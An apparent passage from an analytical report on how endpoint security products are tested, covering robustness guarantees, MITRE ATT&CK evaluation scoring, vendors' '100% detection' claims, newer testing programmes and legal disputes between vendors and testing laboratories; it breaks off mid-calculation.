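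These results are a reason not to assume that s, the share of missed files that other layers catch, is always high. They do not measure s for commercial products, whose behaviour monitors watch programs on real computers. The study used reports from an emulator, which imitates Windows, and the researchers describe this kind of analysis as less accurate than static detection. The attacks could also have been stronger, since nobody attacked the behaviour stage directly or used the whole system's verdicts to improve the files. These detectors are therefore probably less robust than the study found.

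### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Attack tests can only put a ceiling on the robust detection rate. Certified robustness provides a floor. A detector is certifiably robust on a particular malicious file if there is a proof that no change from a stated set, M, can turn its verdict into "harmless". If C is the share of malicious files with such a proof and A is the share that survive the best known attack, then

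C ≤ R ≤ A

For example, if the proof works for 30% of malicious files and the best attack leaves 45% detected, R is between 30% and 45%.

One way to get such a proof is by voting. Suppose a detector cuts a file into 20 pieces, judges each piece separately and follows the majority. For one malicious file, 15 pieces vote "malicious" and five vote "harmless". An attacker who rewrites one piece can change at most one vote. With m malicious votes, h harmless votes and k rewritten pieces, the verdict is safe as long as

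m − k > h + k

Here that means 15 − k > 5 + k, so the attacker can rewrite any four pieces and the file will still lose the vote by at least 11 to nine. This guarantee, which no attack test can provide, holds whatever the attacker writes in those pieces, even if the attacker has a full copy of the model and unlimited computing power.

But the proof assumes that the file still has 20 pieces, because M did not include additions. If the attacker may add 11 pieces that each count as a "harmless" vote, the result becomes 16 to 15 for "harmless" and the file gets through, even though the proof was correct.

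A monotonic model has the opposite gap, because its guarantee covers additions that only increase its feature values, but not removing or rewriting the part of the program that produced a feature. Malware authors can make all of these changes, or rewrite a program from scratch. A certificate is therefore useful only to the extent that it covers the changes attackers would realistically make.

Detectors hardened by training have a similar limit, although they come with no proof. *REPLICANT* found that such training gave less protection as attackers could make more kinds of changes that the defender had not trained against.

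A certificate also doesn't cover false alarms or malware that the detector missed in its original form. A model that flagged every file would be perfectly robust, but it would be useless as a detector. If an allowlist wrongly includes a malicious file, the product will let the file run without checking it with the certified model.

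## Tests of whole products by laboratories and attack emulation

Studies of single engines cannot show how often the rest of a product would have caught the malware. Testing laboratories provide better evidence because they install the complete product and run whole attacks against the computers it protects. Products usually do far better in these tests than engines do when researchers target them directly, partly because of the products' extra layers and partly because the tests are easier in several ways.

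### How a whole-product test runs

In an attack emulation test, the tester builds a small copy of a company's network and installs the product on it, with settings that the vendor has supplied or agreed to. The tester then picks one or more real hacking groups, works out from public reports how they break into organisations, and repeats their attacks in stages. An attack might begin with a malicious email, then take over one computer, steal passwords, spread to other computers and copy or lock the victim's files. For each stage, the tester records whether the product blocked it, reported it or missed it.

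In a detection test, the product is allowed to raise alarms but not to intervene, so the attack runs to the end and the tester can check every stage. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) describes such a test with a 14-step attack. In a protection test, the product is allowed to block the attack, and the tester records how far it got.

Neither is an adaptive attack like Skylight's on Cylance. A laboratory copies an attack that criminals designed for other victims and does not redesign the attack when the product catches it. According to *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a notice from AMTSO, the anti-malware industry's testing-standards body, SE Labs chose targeted attacks that used "well established techniques" for its regular endpoint test that quarter. Such a test can measure a whole product's ordinary detection rate but not its robust detection rate.

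### What MITRE records and why it names no winner

The best-known emulations are the ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE has run since 2018 on products that vendors volunteer. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, which it divides into tactics (an attacker's aims, such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that one team at MITRE selects and studies the hacking groups to emulate, another builds the tools and carries out the attack, and a third works out what a product should detect.

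MITRE divides each attack into small actions, or substeps, and rates what the product showed for each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, set out the ratings that MITRE used by 2022:

| Rating | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | No sign of the action |
| Telemetry | A record of the action, but no judgement that it was malicious |
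| General | An alarm without an explanation |
| Tactic | An alarm that explained the attacker's aim |
| Technique | An alarm that explained the aim and the method |

MITRE also marked alarms that came late or appeared only after the vendor changed its settings. It gave separate ratings for products that had no sensor on the system under attack.

MITRE does not use these ratings to rank vendors. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that ran the programme, describes the work as a collaboration in which each vendor shows its own approach to detecting threats, so there are no "scores, rankings, or ratings". This is reasonable because no single ranking would suit every buyer. One company may want every suspicious action recorded for its analysts, while another has two security staff and needs a few reliable alarms. But without an official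 summary, vendors can publish their own summaries of the results.

The collaboration also limits what the results can prove. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test", because MITRE announces the hacking group in advance and vendors can adjust their products as they go. Lex Crumpton, the programme's technical lead, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors do not know which of its published techniques MITRE will choose. According to CyberScoop, vendors may improve their detection logic after the detection phase, and the protection phase then uses malicious activity they have not seen.

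The protection phase is the better test of how a product handles a new attack, because in the detection phase the vendor may adapt while the attack stays the same, the reverse of an adaptive attack.

### What step-by-step scoring can hide

Shen and colleagues at Northwestern University and Zhejiang University analysed about 16,400 detection results from the four rounds that MITRE ran between 2018 and 2022. They found that vendors had claimed perfect or near-perfect results that the published data did not support.

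The paper's main example is CrowdStrike, which claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Those steps contained 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product left no record of 22 of them and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. It therefore raised alarms for 64 substeps, or 37%. Another figure in the paper implies about 70 alarms, or 40%.

CrowdStrike's claim may still be true in a narrow sense, if a step counts as detected when the product notices any part of it. A step in that round had about nine substeps on average. If a product has a 37% chance of raising an alarm for each one, independently of the others, its chance of raising at least one alarm in the step is

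1 − (1 − 0.37)⁹ ≈ 98%

A product that misses most of what an attacker does can therefore get a nearly perfect score when results are counted by step. That may be good enough for a customer whose staff investigate every alarm quickly, but it is much weaker than what most buyers would take "100% detection" to mean.

A count of detections also doesn't show how useful they are. A product that records every substep without raising an alarm and one that identifies the technique used in each both have 100% visibility. Shen and colleagues therefore gave each visible substep one point for a bare record, two for an unexplained alarm, three if the product identified the tactic and four if it identified the technique, then divided the total by the maximum possible. On this scale the first product would score 25% and the second 100%. The researchers chose the weights by intuition, so small differences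 between products' scores mean little.

The same technique name can cover very different methods, so detecting a technique in one evaluation shows only that a product can detect one version of it. Every product in MITRE's 2020 round detected the packing of stolen data into an archive, but only one of 30 did in 2022, when MITRE used a different method. The products had probably not become worse, since most of them detected more of the attack overall than in the earlier round.

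The protection rates also don't show how early products blocked an attack. In the 2022 round, 21 of 22 products blocked the first attack and 21 blocked the second, a rate of 95.5% for each. Most blocked the first attack at its opening step. Only about half blocked the second when the attacker downloaded and ran a malicious program, and the others blocked it once the program was collecting information about the system.

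Step-by-step scoring can also be unfair to the products, because many harmful actions look innocent in isolation and a good product judges them by what came before. Shen and colleagues redrew the 2022 attacks as networks of cause and effect and checked whether each product had recorded enough to connect the steps. Of the 30 products, 25 had. Cylance's was one of the five that had not, because its records split the attack into 11 pieces instead of one for each of the six computers.

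In the same round, MITRE split one connected attack from the detection phase into four separate protection tests, which removed that context. The products blocked one test 90.9% of the time, but the other three only 72.7%, 68.2% and 54.5% of the time. That last test had just two steps, in which the attacker copied information that an administrator might also copy.

MITRE's data from these rounds did not include the number of false alarms. A vendor could therefore have set its product to flag far more activity than any customer would tolerate without hurting its results.

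### The 2025 round

MITRE (2024) began to address this by announcing that it would look at true and false positives. MITRE (2025) published the next results on 10 December 2025. The attacks imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff and abusing cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. For the first time, part of the attack took place in the cloud. Eleven vendors took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure.

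MITRE made the network larger and more realistic, and included computers that did not run the vendors' software, such as a contractor's laptop. According to *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis by the US research firm Forrester, these computers were a blind spot for many products. Forrester also points out that the vendors did not enter comparable products. In earlier years most had entered their EDR tool, but some now combined it with tools for networks, email or the cloud. A customer who buys only the EDR tool from one of these vendors cannot expect the same result.

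In one of the seven protection tests, MITRE did only harmless things, so any blocking was a mistake. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker altered the trust settings of a login system, because legitimate administration was too difficult to distinguish from an attack. Products face the same difficulty at customers' sites, so MITRE probably removed one of the more informative cases.

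Any claim of "100% protection" in 2025 was therefore based on only five attack tests. Stopping all five is a good result, but the sample is small. A product that would stop 80% of similar attacks has about a one-in-three chance of stopping five in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of alarms for each detection scenario, because they grouped related events into a single case. Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, though many were low or medium priority and customers may never see some of them.

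### "100%" claims and the argument over them

In 2025, several vendors advertised 100% rates in particular categories. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) noted that they mostly avoided declaring victory, as some had done before. Sophos reported "zero misses" in detection. Forrester's finding that Sophos blocked harmless activity came from a different test, so the two results are compatible, but a buyer who saw only the first would get an incomplete picture.

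Vendors can produce a perfect score in many ways. According to Techzine, only Palo Alto Networks claimed a "perfect score" in 2023, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100% by counting substeps that their products had recorded without raising an alarm. In *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Cynet complains that when MITRE could not assess some substeps for a vendor, rivals counted them as that vendor's misses. If a product detects 76 of 80 substeps and MITRE cannot assess the other four, its detection rate is 100% (76/76) with those four left out and 95% (76/80) with them counted as misses. Cynet is right that leaving them out is fairer, but it sells a competing product, and its own comparison used the results from before vendors changed their settings.

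Forrester has criticised vendors' claims of 100% detection for years. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) explains that some techniques in the evaluations, such as opening a command window, can be completely harmless. MITRE itself used another to generate innocent background activity. A product that raised an alarm every time such a technique was used would detect all the attacker's uses of it, but would be intolerable in an office. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen, quoted in SecurityWeek, thought that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only the favourable parts of its results, using unrealistic settings or treating a learning exercise as a contest. Another Forrester post, *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, argues that detecting an attack modelled on a known group should be "the floor for what security products can do".

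There is evidence for the charge about settings. Techzine reports that when MITRE added much more background activity in 2024, some vendors responded by raising alarms for all kinds of it. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of the product that the vendor tunes for the test and ordinary customers never receive. He also says that many vendors added a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool to their lists of known threats during the 2023 round. Chelmo works in marketing at Exabeam, whose software analyses data from other companies' EDR products, and he does not name the vendors or give evidence for the accusation.

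His proposed remedy is to test an ordinary copy of the product, bought from a reseller. This removes the most obvious opportunity for a vendor to prepare a special version. He cites Karantzas and Patsakis, of the University of Piraeus in Greece, as having shown that this works. Their study is the main university test of complete EDR products.

But some vendors do have strong results, so it would be unfair to treat every claim of 100% as a trick. TechSpective (2025) argues that some products perform better than others in the raw data and gives CrowdStrike as its example. The company claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives in 2025. Its president, Michael Sentonas, said it had also aimed for one of the lowest alarm counts, because a product that raises alarms about everything to "game the test" would be unusable.

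Forrester's account supports him on two points. CrowdStrike raised few alarms, and it was not among the vendors that blocked harmless activity. It could not have achieved either result with oversensitive settings. CrowdStrike's 2025 claim is therefore much better founded than its 2020 claim, but it covers only two emulated groups and five attack tests in a laboratory, and nobody had designed the attacks to defeat CrowdStrike.

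### Why vendors left

Another reason MITRE's evaluations became less informative is that most participants stopped taking part. MITRE Engenuity reported 30 participants in 2023, as in 2022, though Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) counts 29. The number fell to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Three of the largest vendors announced their withdrawal from the 2025 round. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft did so in June, saying it wanted to focus its resources on its Secure Future Initiative and new products. In December 2024, it had used its results to promote Defender. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to focus on customers' needs and its own product plans. Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason, adding that it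 still believed in independent testing and took part in many other tests.

These explanations are plausible, though they may be incomplete. Chelmo says that vendors' teams spend months preparing, and Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the evaluations take a lot of vendors' time and staff. Clancy also accepted some of the blame, saying that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A forum in which vendors had helped set each year's objectives had lapsed over the previous couple of years.

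Others thought the exercise had become a publicity contest. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater" on LinkedIn, three months before his own company advertised its perfect results. Vendors also have a commercial reason to be cautious, because although they can advertise a good result, a bad one, Chelmo writes, means months of damage control. Palo Alto Networks said it had achieved 100% technique-level detection in the previous two evaluations. A company in that position can gain little from another round and could lose its record.

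The departures make the results hard to compare over time. According to Techzine, the average detection score was 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. In 2024 about two-thirds of the participants detected less than half, partly because of a scoring method in which one missed alarm could cause a second failure. In 2025 the average was almost 100%, which Techzine takes as a sign that the evaluation no longer separates good products from bad ones. Both this and Clancy's admission that the test had become too hard can be right, because the work of preparing for a complicated test may have driven away all but the vendors that were ready to do it.

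MITRE has tried to repair the programme. Clancy promised to revive the vendor forum for 2026, and in February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK. It lists a Microsoft security executive among the council's members. In May, the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would join the 2026 evaluations but did not say which round. No results from a 2026 enterprise round appear to have been published by early December.

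### PIVOT and AV-Comparatives

Some of the vendors have moved to PIVOT, a new programme from SE Labs, the London company that tested Cylance's old model in 2018. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that SE Labs launched PIVOT on 15 September 2026 and that the company's hackers had been attacking products since July. The participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

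SE Labs' rules address several complaints about MITRE's evaluations. SE Labs publishes its method beforehand. It forbids artificial settings, so products should run much as they do for customers. Vendors know when the test period starts and ends but not when an attack will come. The testers follow each attack to its end, which should show whether a product stopped the intruder early or raised an alarm while the intruder carried on. SE Labs also gives its evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before publication so that they can check its conclusions.

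Giving outside analysts access to the evidence is a real improvement on a certificate and a press release, but they will be checking attacks that SE Labs chose and carried out rather than running their own. SE Labs also has vendors among its customers, and its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* promises them reports that support "credible marketing". SE Labs ran a private pilot with Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro, and called it "a resounding success" without publishing any product's results. It has promised to publish the full results from all vendors in the main test. If it does, vendors will not be able to hide bad results.

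AV-Comparatives, an established testing laboratory, runs another annual test of complete enterprise products. According to its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), the laboratory uses complex, multi-stage attacks and expects products to analyse where an attack came from as well as stop it. In September, it announced in *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) that 11 of 14 products had passed the 2026 test.

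DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), a short machine-written report, adds that the test used 50 attack scenarios, some built by the laboratory with the help of AI, and that each of the 11 products had a combined protection score of at least 92%. If that score were simply the share of scenarios stopped, a product could fail to stop four of the 50 attacks and still receive the top certificate. Bitdefender (2026), which makes one of the 11 products, announced "100% Prevention and Near-Perfect Detection Rates".

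The AV-Comparatives test has 50 scenarios, so it gives a much steadier estimate than MITRE's five attack tests. It also produced some failures, so it can still distinguish between products. The 11 certificates are good evidence that leading products stop most attacks of the kinds the laboratory tried. Using AI to build scenarios may make them more varied, but it does not make the attacks adaptive.

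### Why whole products do better than engines

Researchers who altered malware to evade a particular engine often got most of it through, while complete products stop nearly everything in laboratory tests. This is partly because the engine studies let the attacker try many versions of a file and count a success if any one gets through, whereas a whole-product test gives the attacker one attempt and the product many chances to stop it.

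Suppose an attack has ten stages and the product has only a 20% chance of recognising each one. If the chances are independent, the product stops the attack somewhere with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The 2022 results fit the idea that an attack with more steps gives a product more chances to block it. Products blocked 95.5% of the first two attacks, which had many steps, but only 54.5% of the two-step fragment. These chances are not independent, though, because an attacker who has disabled or deceived a product at one step may have an easier time at the next.

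Customers benefit from this advantage, but the other reasons for the difference are less reassuring. The laboratories imitate known groups, whose methods vendors have studied and built detections for. In MITRE's evaluations, vendors prepare for months and can adjust their products partway through. They also choose whether to enter, so the average describes vendors that expected the effort to be worthwhile. None of these conditions holds for a company attacked by someone who has bought the same product and practised on it.

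The few direct attacks on complete products had more success. Skylight's malware got past Cylance's full product, and programs written by Avery's language model sometimes got past Microsoft's. Both tests covered only individual malicious programs, so neither gives a failure rate for complete intrusions. But both show that extra layers of protection do not always make up for a weakness that an attacker has found.

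Laboratories already have the products, hackers and network to measure this more directly. They could let the hackers keep a copy of each product and revise the attack every time it failed, then record how many days of work it took to complete the attack unnoticed. The criminals whose test computers Sophos examined in 2026 were already working in much the same way. Such a test would cost more than running a fixed attack, and few vendors would welcome the results.

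## Disputes over who may test and publish

A vendor that dislikes a test can decline to take part, as some of the largest vendors did in MITRE's 2025 round. It can also refuse to sell a tester its product, forbid customers to publish results, supply the test malware itself, or go to court. Between 2016 and 2019, endpoint vendors accused each other of most of these things, and the disputes greatly affected what buyers could find out. One dispute also showed that an independent laboratory can get a test badly wrong.

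### Cylance's stage show and the Sophos video

In 2016 Cylance toured with a demonstration called "Unbelievable", in which its product caught nearly all the malware and its rivals' products did much worse. According to Sophos, one of those rivals, a customer at a Las Vegas show asked to see how Cylance had configured the Sophos product and found that important default protections were switched off. Sophos said its product beat Cylance's when Cylance turned them on and reran the test.

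Sophos then ran its own comparison, using default and recommended settings, and posted a video of it. Cylance contacted the reseller that had given Sophos access to the Cylance product, rather than Sophos itself. It raised concerns about the licence and threatened "retribution" unless the reseller got the video withdrawn. Sophos took the video down to protect the reseller, which feared a lawsuit, but said it stood by the results.

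Nearly all of this account comes from Sophos, and iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reported the threat as an allegation. Cylance saw itself as a reformer, and its *From Finland to Israel to Silicon Valley* (2016) described its work as "publicly calling out flawed performance testing methodologies" that misled customers. Sophos also said Cylance was violating rivals' licences by using their products in its shows. If so, both companies were comparing products without permission, and buyers saw whichever comparison stayed public.

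Sophos published two sets of figures to support its case. It had asked MRG Effitas to test both products on malware only minutes old, and reported that its own product blocked 97% and Cylance's 91%. Sophos would have had little reason to publish those results if it had lost. A December 2015 test by the German laboratory AV-TEST is more useful. Cylance scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection, close to Sophos's 6, but it raised 26 false alarms against a group average of three, a weakness that a demonstration using only malware would not expose.

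### Seven harmless files out of 48

In April 2017, the technology site Ars Technica reported that an engineer considering Cylance's product had tested it on 48 files supplied by the company. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and competing products flagged most of them. After examining the files more closely, the engineer suspected that Cylance had included fake malware that only its own product would catch.

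Seven of the nine files in question were harmless, though some reports say all nine were. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* quotes Ars Technica as reporting that tests by the customer, Ars Technica itself and independent researchers showed that two of the nine contained malware.

Those seven files were enough to change the ranking. A perfect product would have flagged the 41 real pieces of malware and left the other seven alone, for a score of

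41/48 ≈ 85%

Cylance's product scored 100% by flagging all 48 files in the test set, including seven that were harmless. Its false positive rate on this set was therefore 100%. SecurityWeek gave the rate as just over 14.5%, but that figure (7/48) is the share of the whole test set that was mislabelled. The 100% false positive rate is weak evidence of how the product treats ordinary software, because the seven harmless files were damaged copies of malware.

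Cylance admitted in *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) that it had distributed broken files, "but only by accident". It had been downloading known malware and automatically repackaging it to no longer match existing signatures. It first used the repackaged files to test its own and other products, and later gave them to partners and potential customers. The repackaging sometimes damaged a file so that it no longer ran. Cylance said it had fixed the process months earlier and now checked that each file worked before sharing it.

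Its head of industry relations, Chad Skipper, offered a different defence in TechSpective's *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2017). He said real attackers also repackage malware and produce files that do nothing, so the broken samples resembled what customers would meet. He was probably right about attackers, but a product does no harm by either flagging or ignoring malware that doesn't run, so such a file can't show which product protects better. Cylance made the same point in its own post, telling buyers that a sample that doesn't run is useless for testing.

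The mistake could plausibly have been an accident, since an automated system made the files. But it helped Cylance whether or not anyone intended it, and only an unusually careful customer noticed. Cylance was right that a test on well-known files favours products that rely on signatures. Established laboratories knew this, though, and one independent tester told SecurityWeek he thought most laboratories collect new threats themselves for comparative tests.

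Cylance advised buyers to test products themselves and distrust paid reports. John Shaw, a Sophos executive, thought it nearly impossible for an individual customer to run a realistic and statistically meaningful test. The buyer in this case needed help from a news site and outside researchers to analyze nine files. Roberts (2017) argued more broadly in *Cyber Firms Behaving Badly* that poor performance can stay hidden for a long time because security companies have huge marketing budgets and few people understand their technology.

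Vikram Phatak, chief executive of the testing company NSS Labs, was the only one of the people who spoke to SecurityWeek to defend Cylance. He said Cylance's execution had been "problematic, but not their approach". By then NSS Labs was in court over a test of another vendor's product.

### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

NSS Labs sold comparisons of security products to subscribers and also ran private tests for vendors. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its endpoint product, Falcon, in private. CrowdStrike rejected the results as inaccurate, and NSS tested again. While they were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a public comparison. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS obtained the software through another company, Constellation, and tested it.

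CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before the RSA Conference, a major trade event where NSS planned to present its results. It asked the court to stop NSS from publicly testing Falcon or publishing anything about it. Judge Sleet of the US District Court for the District of Delaware found none of CrowdStrike's three main arguments persuasive at that stage (*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, 2017).

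CrowdStrike first argued that NSS had broken their private contract. The judge said the contract restricted NSS's use of confidential information from the private tests, and he saw no convincing evidence that NSS had used any of it in the public test. CrowdStrike also accused NSS of inducing Constellation to break its licence, but any such inducement was already over, and an order could not undo it. Finally, CrowdStrike said that NSS had misappropriated its trade secrets. But NSS had tested Falcon as a black box, and its report described how well the product stopped attacks without revealing how it worked.

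The judge then weighed the harm to each company. He wrote that NSS's business would be in jeopardy if a vendor could block a report whenever it disputed the method. An order would suppress "likely true and legitimately obtained data", whereas CrowdStrike could answer a bad report by publishing evidence of its faults. He thought the public would benefit from that exchange. He refused the order on 13 February (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Judge Sleet Denies Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction*, 2017).

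NSS published the next morning and gave Falcon a "caution", the lowest of its three ratings. The public debate the judge had hoped for never properly took place. CyberScoop's *How a failed lawsuit trailed CrowdStrike into the RSA Conference* (2017) reported that the free version of the results was limited and that a subscription including the full report could cost more than $12,000. CrowdStrike said that NSS had used a "sham transaction" to get the software and had tested it badly. Phatak said the continuing lawsuit limited how far NSS could respond.

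The case ended in May 2019 with a confidential settlement, and NSS retracted its results. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's statement that the testing was "incomplete and the product was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". NSS acknowledged that the results were inaccurate and did not meet its standards for publication. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS apologised to CrowdStrike.

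CrowdStrike's complaint about the test seems to have been right at least on the essential point. NSS apologized as part of a settlement, which is weaker evidence than a free admission, and outsiders do not know what each side gave up. But NSS admitted a specific technical error that damaged its own reputation, and it had already acknowledged that the results were partly incomplete. Sophos had accused Cylance of doing the same on stage, testing a product with its blocking features off. NSS was an independent tester without a competitor's motive to do this, but it still made the mistake.

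For 27 months, buyers had a published rating that was wrong. The judge's phrase "likely true" was too generous, though he had only three days and little evidence. He still had good reason to refuse the order, because CrowdStrike's legal arguments mostly concerned how NSS had obtained the software and what it had promised, and a vendor could have used nearly the same arguments to suppress an accurate report. A quick retest by a second laboratory, with settings both sides had agreed on, would have served buyers better than an injunction or two years of litigation.

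### Licences that forbid publication

CrowdStrike's case relied partly on its standard terms, which barred customers from giving third parties access to the product and from conducting "any competitive analysis" of it. Similar restrictions were in CrowdStrike's terms as of July 2026, under which customers could not conduct "stress tests, competitive benchmarking or analysis" or "publish any performance data". Those terms also banned reverse engineering, except where the law overrides the ban.

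The same clause lets customers compare CrowdStrike's products with others for their own internal use. A company with a capable security team can find out how a product performs on its own network, but it can't share the results with anyone else. Companies may therefore repeat each other's work, and later buyers can't learn from it.

Vendors have good reason to worry about careless comparisons, as the NSS test showed, but a clause like this bans good tests as well as bad ones. It also helps explain why so much academic work leaves products unnamed. Fleshman and colleagues' 2018 study found that one antivirus product missed six times as many altered files as another, but licence terms kept the products' names out of the study, so buyers could not learn from it which was which.

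These terms also hinder Chelmo's proposal that testers buy an ordinary copy of a product from a reseller. NSS did much the same in 2017 and ended up in court, and the reseller that helped Sophos feared a lawsuit over a video.

US law may limit such clauses. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop a party from assessing the performance of a product or service. Judge Sleet cited the Act as a sign of the public's interest in such assessments, but he did not rule on whether CrowdStrike's terms were valid. A small laboratory that relied on the Act could still have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether such terms are valid.

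### The antitrust suit over testing standards

In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body, accusing them of conspiring to keep it from testing the vendors' products. NSS alleged that vendors had agreed at a February 2017 meeting in San Francisco to have AMTSO write a standard and then boycott any tester that did not follow it. It also accused the vendors of coordinating licence terms that prohibited comparative testing.

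AMTSO adopted the standard in May 2018. It requires laboratories to send vendors a test plan in advance, but it does not tell laboratories how to test. NSS argued that the advance notice let vendors prepare their products for the threats in the test, which defeated the purpose of an independent check. NSS cited an email from a Symantec employee saying that the company would not deal with testers that ignored the standard.

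The US Department of Justice partly supported NSS. AMTSO had claimed a legal protection available only to standards bodies that no single interest group dominates. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the department noted AMTSO's admission that "vendors do numerically outnumber testers" among its members, and urged the court not to assume that the protection applied. The department did not say that a conspiracy had taken place.

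In August 2019, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS to revise it (*Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, 2019). The judge found that NSS had given no facts connecting ESET with the alleged agreement, and that ESET had voted against the standard. The standard was voluntary, and NSS was still testing without following it. NSS had also failed to define the market properly or to show that competition had suffered. The judge left open whether AMTSO qualified for the protection.

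NSS filed a revised complaint in October, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. The defendants again asked the court to dismiss it, and NSS dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its reply was due. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure" over the past year, but AMTSO did not say what, if anything, it had changed. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", SearchSecurity reported in *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

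The dismissal was based on the text of NSS's complaint. No court heard evidence on whether vendors had agreed to boycott the company, so the accusation remains unproved.

NSS had meanwhile become gentler with vendors. In its 2019 endpoint comparison, it removed the names of vendors that received low scores and "caution" ratings, a policy its chief executive described as "promote, not demote". Buyers could no longer tell whether a vendor was missing from the results because its product had done badly or because NSS had never tested it.

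NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020. It blamed the pandemic, but former employees said in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* that its money troubles had begun well before. Its reports are now free in an online *Research Library* run by the nonprofit CyberRatings.org, but they are too old to help anyone choose between the products they describe.

### What AMTSO's standard requires

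Version 1.2 of AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) addresses several of these disputes. Version 1.3 was in force by January 2026, as AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) shows.

Under the 2019 version, a tester must send out its plan between five business days and two months before the test begins. The plan must state the test's purpose, the types of threat, the product settings, the scoring method and how the tester collects and checks its malware. It must also explain what evidence vendors will receive and whether they can dispute the results. A vendor may ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester can refuse.

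Vendors can become official participants for free and may then check how the tester has configured their product and publish comments on the results. In return, they must disclose conflicts of interest, any feature that interferes with accurate testing, and any important difference between the tested version and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a version specially prepared to do well in a test a "golden sample". The standard also forbids vendors from changing a product during a test to influence the result.

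The right to check settings would probably have prevented NSS's mistake with Falcon. NSS's objection to advance notice has some merit, because a vendor that knows the types of threat can concentrate on them for a few weeks. But under the standard, testers should reveal enough to show that the samples are relevant, though not so much that vendors can influence the result. They don't have to hand over the files beforehand.

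Advance notice would also matter less in an adaptive test, because a vendor cannot prepare for attacks that the testers have not yet devised. The vendor could use the notice to check that its product was properly configured, and the testers could then adapt their attacks to any improvements.

Vendors had a large role in writing these rules. Of the 15 people whom AMTSO lists as members of the working group for version 1.2, ten came from companies that sell security software and two from testing laboratories. NSS and Cylance's Chad Skipper had both contributed to an earlier version. AMTSO says its approval means that a test followed the process and does not guarantee that the results are accurate.

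AMTSO's work now extends to agentic security products, which use AI agents that can act on their own. Its *Documents* page lists guidelines, adopted in September 2026, for testing protections in these products.

### Who pays for a test

Each way of funding a testing laboratory brings its own problem. NSS charged vendors nothing to appear in its group tests and sold the results to subscribers, so most people could not read them in full. It also sold private tests to the vendors it rated. AV-Comparatives publishes its main results for free. It receives money from public bodies, including the European Union and the Tyrol regional government, and from magazines and private companies that commission tests.

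A commissioned test can be honest work, as SE Labs' 2018 test of Cylance's old model was. AMTSO's standard requires testers to treat all products fairly no matter who commissioned the test, and its definition of fairness rules out undisclosed conflicts of interest. Readers can then see that a vendor paid. But if the laboratory agrees, the party that commissions a test may formally act as the tester, with the laboratory as its subcontractor. A respected laboratory's name on a report therefore doesn't show who made the main decisions.

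Unpublished tests are harder to deal with. AMTSO does not certify private tests, which are those that neither side intends to publish or mention. Suppose a product stops 95% of attacks and a laboratory tries 20 of them. The chance of a perfect score is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If the vendor pays for four such tests, each with different attacks, the chance that at least one is perfect is

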